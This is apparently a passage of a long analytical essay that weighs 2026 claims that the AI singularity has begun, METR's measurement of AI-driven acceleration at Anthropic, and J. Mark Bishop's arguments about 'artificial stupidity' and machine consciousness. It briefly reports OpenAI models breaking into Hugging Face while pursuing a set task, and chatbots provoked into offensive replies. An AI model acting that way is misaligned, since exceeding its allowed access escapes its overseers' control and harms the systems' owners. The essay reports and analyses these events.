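| Hassabis | 20 May | "in the foothills of the singularity" | Unclear, and not there yet |
| Musk | 22 July | "We are in the Singularity" | Accelerating change, judging by the post it answered |
| Altman | 25 July | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | Intelligence explosion, in an early and gradual form |
| Clark | 17 October | "The singularity is here" | Accelerating change |

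Of these statements, only Clark's came with a definition of the singularity, in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. That is the accelerating-change meaning, although Clark called the lecture *Inside the Event Horizon* and quoted Vinge on discarding our models. Clark also told the audience what to expect in the coming years, which nobody could do if the singularity in Vinge's sense had begun.

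Readers have to infer what Altman meant from his June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. Shivam reports that the essay describes a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes it from an AI system rewriting its own code without help. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Altman as writing that same June, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," yet Altman announced the singularity's arrival as news thirteen months later.

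### The replies

Business Insider asked several researchers whether Altman was right, and most of them said no. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered "No, and nor does Altman". (TechCentral (2026) credits that wording to Forbes, while Shivam credits Russell's argument to Business Insider.) Russell argued that Altman expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. On this view, the singularity means an intelligence explosion, which cannot start before machines do much of the research. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville objected to the looser meaning, saying "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

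Nick Bostrom was less dismissive. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* repeats his comparison with falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon and everything still seems the same. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but said that current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave the fullest rebuttal in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, which takes the definitions one at a time. He argues that people have not merged with computers, can still switch the machines off, and can still foresee some of what is coming. He adds that AI has not surpassed the best humans at everything, as Good's definition requires. He thought "foothills" was a safer word. Marcus had earlier drawn up ten tasks with the AI researcher Miles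 Brundage, and by Marcus's count AI could do no more than two. The tasks include making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Marcus's count dates from the summer, before OpenAI's October release of 722 AI-written papers on more than 370 open mathematical problems, so it may now be too low.

Only James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman. Barrat told Business Insider that the Hugging Face break-in showed AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed, telling Fortune that the models were pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

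### Faster progress in AI, ordinary growth in the economy

Clark's meaning is the easiest to test. If AI is speeding up technology in general, AI itself should be improving faster than it used to, other sciences should be speeding up as well, and output per hour of work should eventually rise faster.

AI is improving faster than before. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the longest tasks that an AI agent completes at least half the time, based on how long the tasks take a human. According to Shivam, this length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, or between seven and eight doublings in about two years.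 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, at "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest that METR can measure without new tasks.

Companies also release models more often. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model, then 73. A true singularity requires shrinking generation times, and each of these intervals was about 0.4 times the one before. At that rate, infinitely many releases would have fitted into about two years. The next interval would have been about 30 days, but the average for 2026 was roughly 60. Releases are also a poor measure of generations, because companies choose version numbers and launch dates partly for marketing.

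Outside AI, mathematics is the science that has most clearly sped up. Clark's other examples are at an earlier stage. They include drugs largely designed by AI that are still in trials, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment.

The economy shows much less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year before. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years, and at that rate output per hour would take 33 years to double. Total output grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026). But part of this growth came from business investment in the AI build-out, and a new data centre counts towards output when a company builds it, even if it never makes anyone more productive.

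Smaller signs are mixed. Kahn cites an analysis of US census data in which the number of one-person firms has risen 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms has stayed roughly flat. That would make sense if AI now does work that founders once hired people to do. But Marcus points to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired again. Clark's forecast concerns the coming years, so slow productivity growth in 2026 does not refute it, but it does mean that the acceleration is so far visible in AI and a few closely related fields, not in the economy as a whole.

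### How much of AI research AI now does

Fast progress in AI counts as an intelligence explosion only if AI does a large part of the work of improving AI, that work speeds up progress, and the speedup keeps growing.

AI's share of AI research and development has grown quickly at Anthropic. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes an index of how much of this work AI performs. The index uses a six-step scale from Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the bottom step means no AI involvement and the top step means that AI works with no human in the loop. On the step below the top, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. AI led or collaborated closely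 in more than 90% of the work, and was fully autonomous in none of it.

Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages. There is no standard method for this, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the risk of using AI systems to judge the work of AI systems. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. Even so, it weakens Russell's reply to Altman, because a quarter of the research at a leading company is arguably already a "significant fraction". This comes some nineteen months before Altman's date, though at a rival company and with people still supervising.

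The number of AI agents at work is still small by the standards of intelligence explosion models. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI's hardware is 2 million or more.

Google DeepMind's October safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon, however, found no significant overall speed-up in the company's AI research, according to the Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). DeepMind based this judgement on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but agents working alone accounted for only 11.9% of code changes in September, up from 7.5% in April. The rest still needed a person. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments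 and worked out what had gone wrong in training.

Google's 88% covers changes that agents made entirely by themselves, while Anthropic's 26% covers work that AI led under supervision. The two figures therefore do not show that one company is ahead of the other.

Google's executives have made stronger claims than its report. The week Argon came out, co-founder Sergey Brin said Google was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Things may have changed between September and November, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant only that AI helps to build its successors, which the October report already acknowledged. Without newer measurements,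 the report is better evidence than the executives' statements.

### Two years of progress in one

The best evidence on whether AI's help makes progress faster comes from outside the companies. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed its staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one.

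METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the central estimates are right, Anthropic advanced at about twice its old pace with AI's help and would have advanced at about 1.2 times its old pace without it.

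This conflicts with DeepMind's findings less than it seems to. After 1 April 2026, Google's internal index, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That 30% increase in the monthly rate matches the bottom of METR's range. The data were too noisy to rule out no change, so DeepMind did not find a significant speed-up, but it did not show that there was none.

METR's estimate has its own weaknesses. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential material, also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that the redactions make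 METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details might give others "a road map" for going faster.

Anthropic's staff believed AI had sped them up far more. Users of its strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these ratings as very weak evidence, and the gain for the company as a whole was evidently far smaller. In April, Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall pace would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this and guessed that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. If the staff's ratings are at all accurate, the pace doubled at a much smaller productivity gain than Anthropic had expected, though a larger one than Redwood had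 guessed.

This does not amount to an explosion by Chan and colleagues' standard of years of progress within months. A one-off improvement could also produce a single change of pace. Epoch AI's index had already sped up by 90% in 2024, around the time that reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) arrived and long before Claude led any noticeable share of Anthropic's research.

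Testing whether the acceleration is itself growing would require comparing several successive periods, but the figures depend too heavily on which model is taken as the start of a trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, looked at Anthropic's trend up to Mythos Preview, a model that scored far above the earlier line. Growth rises 1.86-fold if the new trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. Even Li and colleagues' ideal observer could need about 17 months to recognise an explosion, and METR had only one year of noisy scores.

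There are still reasons to take the possibility seriously. METR found that AI's contribution was growing and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

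Critics also disagree over how much autonomy the loop needs. Klainerman, a mathematician, argues that improving particular components under human direction is radically different from a process that sustains itself, much as making the molecules of a cell is different from making a living cell. TechCentral asked two South African experts whether the singularity had begun, and both used self-improvement as the test. Steven Boykey Sidley said it had, because Claude will design and write the next Claude. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist, would not confidently say so. Sidley's evidence is a prediction, and Klainerman is right that nobody has shown a machine doing this without people. But the growth equation does not require full autonomy. Improvements could build on each other fast enough under human supervision, although supervision limits how short a generation can get.

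### A sceptical paper, a year later

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi tested the idea of an intelligence explosion against the record of 2023 to 2025 and found "exactly zero instances" of one. A year later, some of the paper's claims have held up better than others.

The claim that no system has shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement still holds. On Anthropic's scale, the share of fully autonomous work is zero. El Louadi also wrote that people, not models, had produced every major new design. No public evidence clearly contradicts this, though the gap between people and models has narrowed. Shivam describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem and closed 97% of the available performance gap, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in about a week. People still chose the problem and wrote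 the scoring rules for the experiment.

The claim that progress had no inflection point was doubtful from the start. El Louadi's graph shows a smooth line from 2012 to 2025, but El Louadi used a standard formula to calculate expected performance from the growth in training compute. The line would have been smooth even if better algorithms had doubled the pace of progress. Epoch AI used actual test scores and found the April 2024 break.

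As evidence of diminishing returns, El Louadi cited a rise in yearly research and development spending from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on the MMLU test fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU is scored out of 100, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks. From the rising spending, El Louadi concluded that the improvement came from human-controlled resources rather than a self-sustaining process. That was a fair description of most of the period, but if METR is right, it no longer describes Anthropic, where progress sped up without faster growth in training compute and AI accounts for most of the speedup.

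### Whether anyone can still see ahead

Evidence that the singularity has begun in the event-horizon sense would be well-informed forecasters going badly wrong because machines had become too clever to follow. Forecasters did go wrong in 2026. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Forecasting AI Futures admits it completely failed to anticipate the jump at Mythos Preview.

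These errors are only a matter of months, though. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, described AI speeding up AI research, and thezvi puts events only several months ahead of its timeline. The future is still predictable if forecasters can describe it two years early and get the dates wrong by only a few months.

Outsiders have trouble seeing what is going on because companies keep their strongest models and their data to themselves. In November, Russell said that the heads of AI companies see more of the latest models than he does and that he did not know where the leading edge was, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. Companies could remove this obstacle by publishing more, but Vinge's horizon would remain even if they published everything.

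Bostrom's version of the horizon is harder to test because a traveller who crosses it notices nothing, so the fact that daily life still feels normal is not evidence against the claim. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that every point on an exponential curve feels like a turning point, so having that feeling now is not evidence for the claim either.

### Which claims hold up

The accelerating-change meaning has the most support. Progress in AI and mathematics has sped up, so Clark's claim is fair as a description of those fields and a forecast about the rest. The event-horizon meaning has almost no support. Bostrom's phrase "first stirrings" is about right for the intelligence explosion. AI now speeds up AI development in at least one company, but nobody has shown that this feedback is strong enough to cause runaway improvement.

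Another measurement like METR's would be more useful than further declarations. If Anthropic is still progressing at about twice its old pace in October 2027, even though AI is doing far more of the work, then 2026 brought a one-time increase in speed. If the pace has doubled again without a matching rise in compute, the returns ratio is probably above 1, and Altman's declaration will have been about a year early.

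## Bishop's argument for embracing AI

On 2 December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence" could end the human race. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about his new communication system, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. Hawking had found such primitive AI very useful, but he feared a machine that could match or surpass people, because it would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

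The following week, J. Mark Bishop, then professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, told The Independent that Hawking's prediction was mistaken but that AI might still threaten humanity (*Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons*). He put the point more briefly in the title of a New Scientist comment, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* (2014), and at more length in a chapter in an academic collection on the risks of AI, *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* (2015).

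Bishop had worked in AI since the 1980s. In an early 2023 podcast interview, Pondering AI's *Plain Talk About Talking AI with J Mark Bishop*, he recalls starting a doctorate on neural networks as an enthusiast and becoming more sceptical after reading the philosopher John Searle. Despite his scepticism, Britain's society for AI researchers elected him chair in 2010. When he wrote the chapter, he was also serving on the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts concerned about armed robots.

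### The argument in steps

Bishop defines the singularity as the point at which AI exceeds human performance on all tasks, after a runaway process in which AI systems design better ones. This definition adds an endpoint to the intelligence-explosion meaning. He holds that the idea depends on strong AI, the thesis that running the right program is enough for a machine to think, understand and be conscious. Weak AI aims only to simulate intelligent behaviour.

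The chapter does not number its premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A singularity can happen only if strong AI is possible.
2. Computers lack phenomenal consciousness (felt experience, such as what pain is like), genuine understanding, and mathematical or creative insight, and no program can supply them.
3. So strong AI is impossible, and a "humanity gap" will always separate the human mind from any AI.
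4. Because of this gap, a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than that AI working alone.
5. So AI will not make people redundant, and the singularity will not come.
6. A machine without these faculties cannot form goals of its own, so it will not set out to subjugate people unless somebody programs it to.
7. So the danger lies in how people design and deploy AI, and AI with humans in the loop may be a force for good.

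The second premise draws on Searle's Chinese room, Roger Penrose's use of a theorem by Kurt Gödel, and Bishop's own "Dancing with Pixies" argument. Bishop told The Independent that the greater power of the human-AI pair is "precisely" what prevents a runaway explosion, so the fourth premise is his reason for thinking one won't happen.

Bishop also appeals to history, noting that researchers have often announced breakthroughs in AI that later proved disappointing. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in which a monkey that climbs a tree gets a little nearer the moon but will never reach it that way. This is a fair warning against extrapolating from early success, but it does not help anyone judge in advance whether a given advance is a dead end or an early step toward the goal.

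Some of Bishop's wording is more cautious than the premises. He says there are "strong grounds" for believing computers will never replicate every human faculty, and he urges caution about calling a machine strongly intelligent until someone has answered the three arguments. His objection also covers only some machines. He thinks meaning depends on having a living body among other bodies in a society, and that putting a computer in a "tin can robot" would not provide this. An artificial system that worked more like an organism might escape the objection. Improving human brains biologically and linking people closely to computers, two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, would also escape it.

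In the podcast, Bishop illustrates his point about goals with a six-legged robot that a fellow student at the University of Reading had built. The robot waddled about for half an hour and then began to walk, and the student said it had learned to walk for itself. Bishop looked at the program's fitness function, the rule that scored each attempt, and saw that random variation combined with that rule was bound to produce walking sooner or later. The goal of walking belonged to the student rather than the robot.

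That seems right but incomplete. The student set the goal, but the machine found the gait itself, so a machine whose goals come from people can still act in ways its makers never intended. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, for example, were pursuing a task that people had set.

### What Bishop fears

Bishop uses the term "artificial stupidity" for the danger of machines that act without understanding what they do. His main worry is autonomous weapons, which Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines as weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The laws of war require soldiers to tell combatants from non-combatants, respond proportionately, and judge whether military or moral necessity justifies force. Bishop doubts that current or foreseeable AI could do any of these reliably.

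Bishop takes an example from the Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity*. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier would recognise her fear and the children's game and hold fire. An autonomous weapon might detect only two armed individuals and a third person running towards it. *Losing Humanity* argues that reading intentions requires emotions, which machines do not have. It is doubtful that this limit is permanent, since a system might learn to recognise fear without feeling it. But a weapon that usually reads intentions correctly will still sometimes kill a family, so Bishop's objection to deploying unreliable weapons does not depend on the claim that reading intentions requires emotions.

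His other worry is that automated systems may drive each other to extremes when nobody is watching. In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon kept responding to each other's prices for an out-of-print scholarly book, Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, until a copy cost $23,698,655.93. Simple rules can produce such a result. For example, if one program always charges 25% more than its rival and the other always matches its rival, each round multiplies the price by 1.25, and a $100 book passes $23 million in the 56th round. Both rules might look sensible to the sellers who chose them, but neither checks whether the price is reasonable.

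Bishop then discusses machine-gun robots that South Korea installed on its border with North Korea in 2010. He imagines North Korea deploying its own, two robot armies facing each other, and a minor incursion escalating into a nuclear confrontation before anyone can stop it. However, the newspaper report he quotes describes stationary robots that people operated remotely from a nearby command centre. These robots had humans in the loop, as Bishop recommends, so the example supports his fear only if the two countries later remove the operators.

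Bishop calls artificial stupidity an existential threat. The border scenario could justify that phrase because it ends in nuclear war, but the book price example could not. The size of the threat depends on how much harm a machine can do before a person intervenes, and most stupid machines cannot do much.

Members of Bishop's committee attended the first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014. On 21 November 2026, a conference there gave governments two more years to develop an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* lists South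 Korea among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

Others shared Bishop's general view at the time. In a 2015 passage Mróz quotes, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote that the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) warned that people will always be tempted to trust machines with more than they were built to do. On this view, better AI could make the problem worse for a while, because people have more reason to trust a system that is nearly always right.

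### What Bishop welcomes

The benefits in the chapter are modest. Robots can clean floors and mow lawns. Instant translation, even if only approximate, can help people talk to each other. AI can also help governments spend money better. Bishop had worked closely on SpendInsight, a system for analysing purchasing. He reports that Britain's National Audit Office evaluated it, and that the system identified potential savings of more than £500 million a year in the National Health Service's purchasing budget. To save that money, the health service's managers would first have had to act on the findings, which makes the system a good example of AI with humans in the loop.

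In 2023 Bishop told Pondering AI that language models were already useful for summarising papers and "phenomenal" at translation. He called their help with programming a brilliant use that he would never have guessed possible a few years earlier. A friend's company was developing glasses that display a translation of what people nearby are saying. Bishop's wife comes from a Greek family who are profoundly deaf, and he hoped the glasses would transform his relationships with them.

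He also had new fears that did not depend on superintelligence or armed robots. He feared that malicious users could generate thousands of believable false web pages at almost no cost and link them together so that search engines ranked them highly, until the internet became "a big open sewer". He also expected most of the gains from AI to go to people who were already wealthy, and he was not optimistic that it would make most people much happier.

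Bishop is therefore less enthusiastic about AI than the chapter's title suggests. He writes in the conclusion, "I think we should be very concerned", and in the closing lines he says only that recent successes *could* prompt him to fall in love with AI again. The title is probably ironic, since it adapts the full title of *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy in which an automatic doomsday device destroys the world. Bishop has stopped worrying about one danger, that machines will outgrow people, and he accepts AI only if people stay in charge of it.

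### Performance without understanding

Like Bishop, Robert Logan ties the singularity to consciousness. The title of his 2017 paper, reprinted in the collection *AI and the Singularity*, calls consciousness "an Essential Condition for the Singularity". But requiring consciousness fits badly with Bishop's own definitions. He defines the singularity by performance and weak AI as the simulation of intelligent behaviour. A program that did everything a good AI researcher does, without understanding any of it, would be weak AI, but it could still design its successor.

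The Chinese room illustrates the difficulty. Searle imagines himself in a room, following an English rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols that mean nothing to him. His written answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he does not understand Chinese, so he concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding. Even if he is right, the people outside could pass in a request, in Chinese, for a better rule book. If the answers are as good as an expert's, they would receive one, and they could use it to ask for a better one still. An intelligence explosion could proceed in this way without any understanding in the room. Searle assumes that the answers are good, so the thought experiment does not show that such a program could exist, but it gives no reason to think that it could not.

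Dancing with Pixies has the same limitation, because it concerns whether a computer feels anything, not what it can do. Penrose's argument does concern what computers can do, because if human mathematicians can establish truths that no computer can, there is a limit on what machines can achieve. But that limit would stop an intelligence explosion only if designing better AI required that kind of mathematical insight.

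It is also possible that consciousness adds nothing to performance. The nineteenth-century biologist Thomas Huxley compared it to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work but doesn't help drive it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness* observes that recent progress in AI makes it look as if Huxley was right, because models keep completing longer programming tasks while their makers ignore consciousness. If so, machines lose nothing by lacking consciousness, and a conscious partner would not make them more powerful. Bishop's fourth premise depends on the missing faculties improving performance.

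In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (2021), Bishop grants that a machine does not always need deep understanding to do a job. But he describes the humanity gap as an unbridgeable gap in problem-solving ability, and says that without understanding, machines will not be able to transfer knowledge smoothly from one field to another. He concludes that AGI "remains as far away as ever".

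The paper's evidence is a series of AI mistakes that no person would make. Researchers altered the surface of a 3D-printed toy turtle so that an image classifier classified it as a rifle from every angle they tested. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day users had gotten it to post racist messages. XiaoIce, a more successful Microsoft chatbot, had remained at an average of 23 turns per conversation for years, which Bishop took as a sign that people tire of talking to something that does not understand them.

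This argument is better than the one in the chapter because it can be tested against events, though they have mostly gone against it. A single language model can now translate, summarise and write programs, and AI agents often complete tasks that would take a person hours. Bishop's forecast that chatbots would keep misbehaving has been more accurate. In 2023 he pointed out that users had provoked ChatGPT into offensive replies, as he had predicted, and that certain odd strings of text made it insult people or define the wrong word. But a system that fails strangely on some inputs may still be very good at research, especially if other programs check its results.

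Bishop maintained his view of machine understanding when he told Pondering AI that language models "don't understand anything" and have no purposes of their own. But he was astonished at what they could do, and wanted philosophers to work out how a program that merely continues a text could replicate so many human skills. This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 argument, because if a machine can acquire so many skills without understanding, its lack of understanding is not a reliable guide to what it will be unable to do next.

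Bishop's case includes one argument that does not depend on the mind. A footnote in the 2020 preprint of the paper quotes François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, who wrote in 2017 that if recursive self-improvement were going to happen, "it would already be happening". This was never strong evidence, because something that isn't happening now can still start a few years later. METR's findings at Anthropic have weakened it further.

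### Whether human-AI teams could run away

Bishop argues that a person with an AI is always more powerful than that AI alone, and that this would hold back an explosion. Only experiments can show whether the premise holds for actual teams, but even if it does, it would not prevent an explosion. In the growth equation with p = 2, capability becomes infinite after two years if the first doubling takes one year. If teams do the research and each is always 20% more capable than its AI would be alone, progress is 1.2² = 1.44 times as fast at any given level of AI, and capability becomes infinite after about 17 months instead of 24.

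The premise does not guarantee that people will matter much, either. If a person adds a fixed amount to the team, equal to the ability of today's AI, then the person doubles the team's power now but adds only 0.1% once AI is a thousand times more capable. The team would still be more powerful than the AI alone, as Bishop says, but few employers would pay for the difference. Bishop also compares the team only with the same AI working alone, so a person using this year's system could lose to next year's system running by itself.

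Bishop could reply that if somebody has to approve every new design, each generation takes at least as long as that person needs to read and think, and by Ord's condition a minimum generation time rules out a true singularity. This would limit the speed of improvement, but Bishop's argument is about power. The delay would also give companies a reason to remove people from the process, since a slightly weaker system that improves ten times as often would soon overtake a stronger one. Somebody would then have to enforce human involvement, because the humanity gap would not guarantee it.

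A loop with people in it can also speed up. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while people were still supervising the work.

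## Whether computers can be conscious, understand or have mathematical insight

Bishop's humanity gap depends on three arguments that computers cannot be conscious, understand or have mathematical insight. The arguments concern computation in general rather than the machines of 2015 or 2026, so any that succeeds applies to every program anyone will ever write. A list of AI's mistakes would not be enough to establish the gap if all three failed.

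### Dancing with Pixies

Bishop's argument about consciousness adapts one that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1988. In the 2002 chapter *Dancing with Pixies*, Bishop supposes that running the right program is enough to make a machine conscious, then derives a consequence that few people would accept.

The example starts with a machine that Alan Turing described. A wheel turns a third of a circle every second, from position A to B to C and back to A, unless a brake holds it in place. A lamp comes on at C. A complete description of the machine has branches, because the next position depends on both the present position and the brake. But if the brake stays off throughout, the wheel keeps repeating the same cycle and never follows the branches for when the brake is on.

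A cup of tea next to the wheel is cooling and its molecules are moving about, so its exact physical state never repeats. We can call its states at seven successive seconds t1 to t7, and write a list that gives each of them a label.

| Second | Position of the wheel | State of the tea | Label for that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | t1 | A |
| 2 | B | t2 | B |
| 3 | C | t3 | C |
| 4 | A | t4 | A |
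| 5 | B | t5 | B |
| 6 | C | t6 | C |
| 7 | A | t7 | A |

With these labels, the tea goes through the same sequence as the wheel. Each state also causes the next, since t1 turns into t2 by the physics of cooling. A person assigns the labels, but Bishop points out that the same is true of computers. Five volts in a chip means TRUE only because engineers chose to read it that way.

The method works for a program of any length. Bishop imagines a robot that supposedly has experiences from when it is switched on until it is switched off. During that time its sensors supply one series of readings, and given those readings, its program follows a single path through its possible states, like the wheel with its brake off. For supporters of strong AI, the material of the computer makes no difference, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum once described one made from toilet rolls and coloured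 stones. So if going through those states gives the robot its experiences, anything else that goes through them must have the same experiences. With a suitable list of labels, the tea goes through them, and with other lists, the tea, the chair and the wall go through the states of every other conscious program.

Bishop calls these stray experiences pixies. Either they are everywhere, or no program makes anything conscious just by running. The first option is panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious. Bishop thinks scientific findings about the physical world are a good reason to reject it, so he accepts the second.

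### If somebody had put the brake on

Chalmers and the philosopher Ron Chrisley object that the tea is not running the program. A system runs a program only if it goes through the right states and would also have done so on other inputs. If somebody had put the brake on after the fourth second, the wheel would have stayed at A, but the tea would still have cooled to t5, which the list labels as B. Bishop admits that it is odd to credit a rock with adding two and two because somebody has marked the question on one part of it and the answer on another.

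A longer list of labels could in principle cover other inputs, but the number of possible sequences of brake settings doubles every second. After 266 seconds there are 2^266, or about 10^80, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Bishop reports Chalmers's result that an arbitrary object would soon need more states than the universe has atoms to match even a trivial program properly. Bishop does not dispute this, which is why his argument fixes the input and considers only one run.

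His rejoinder, which he also published separately as *Counterfactuals Cannot Count*, is that branches the program never takes cannot affect what it feels like to be the robot. The argument starts with a robot at a basketball game that is looking at the players' bright red uniforms and, by assumption, really seeing red. Deleting a branch that its program never enters during the game changes nothing that happens there. More such branches can be deleted, one at a time, until none remain and the robot runs through a fixed sequence of steps. It still goes through the same states and reports seeing red.

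If Chalmers is right, this last robot feels nothing. Its experience of red must then have either vanished suddenly, when somebody deleted a single unused instruction, or faded slowly while the robot went on describing a vivid red. Bishop finds both impossible to believe. He says that an experience that depended on instructions the robot never carried out would depend on something non-physical. He borrowed this form of argument from Chalmers, who had used fading experience to argue that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious.

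The rejoinder is a serious problem for the view that experience depends only on what happens inside a machine while it runs. But deleting a branch physically changes the machine, even if that branch would never have run. A theory could hold that experience depends partly on how a system is built, without appealing to anything non-physical. It would still have to explain why idle parts matter, which nobody has done well.

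Chalmers replied that the two cases differ because the clockwork robot has stopped responding to its surroundings and the simulated brain has not. Bishop answers that if the memory holding the camera's picture sticks on red, the full robot will also report red whatever is in front of it, and Bishop sees no reason why its experience of red should change. This answer fails because the deletions remove the branches that let the program respond to a different picture, while the fault leaves them in place. The faulty robot is cut off from the world, but its program would still respond differently if the stored picture turned green.

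The clockwork robot and the tea also differ in how their states are interpreted. Even without its branches, the robot has a memory with millions of parts, and one short rule, that five volts means TRUE, covers all of them at every moment, including in future runs. The list for the tea needs a new entry every second, and nobody can write it without first knowing what the robot did. Douglas Hofstadter complained similarly in 1981 that matching up states after the event is not science. Bishop replies that the robot can repeat its run with the same input, so its states are known in advance. This is true of the robot, but the tea will have cooled by then and will need a new list.

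One could therefore say that an object runs a program only if its states can be labelled in a simple, reusable way. Bishop could fairly ask how simple the labels must be before the pain starts, since simplicity seems to be a matter of degree and to depend on the observer, while a pain is either there or not. There is no agreed answer. Dancing with Pixies shows that strong AI lacks a good definition of what it means for an object to run a program, but not that such a definition is impossible.

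### Accepting that everything is conscious

Some people accept panpsychism, the conclusion that Bishop takes to be absurd. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* treats all physical processes as computations and acknowledges that this amounts to a kind of panpsychism. Readers who already believe that have no reason to reject a claim because it leads to panpsychism.

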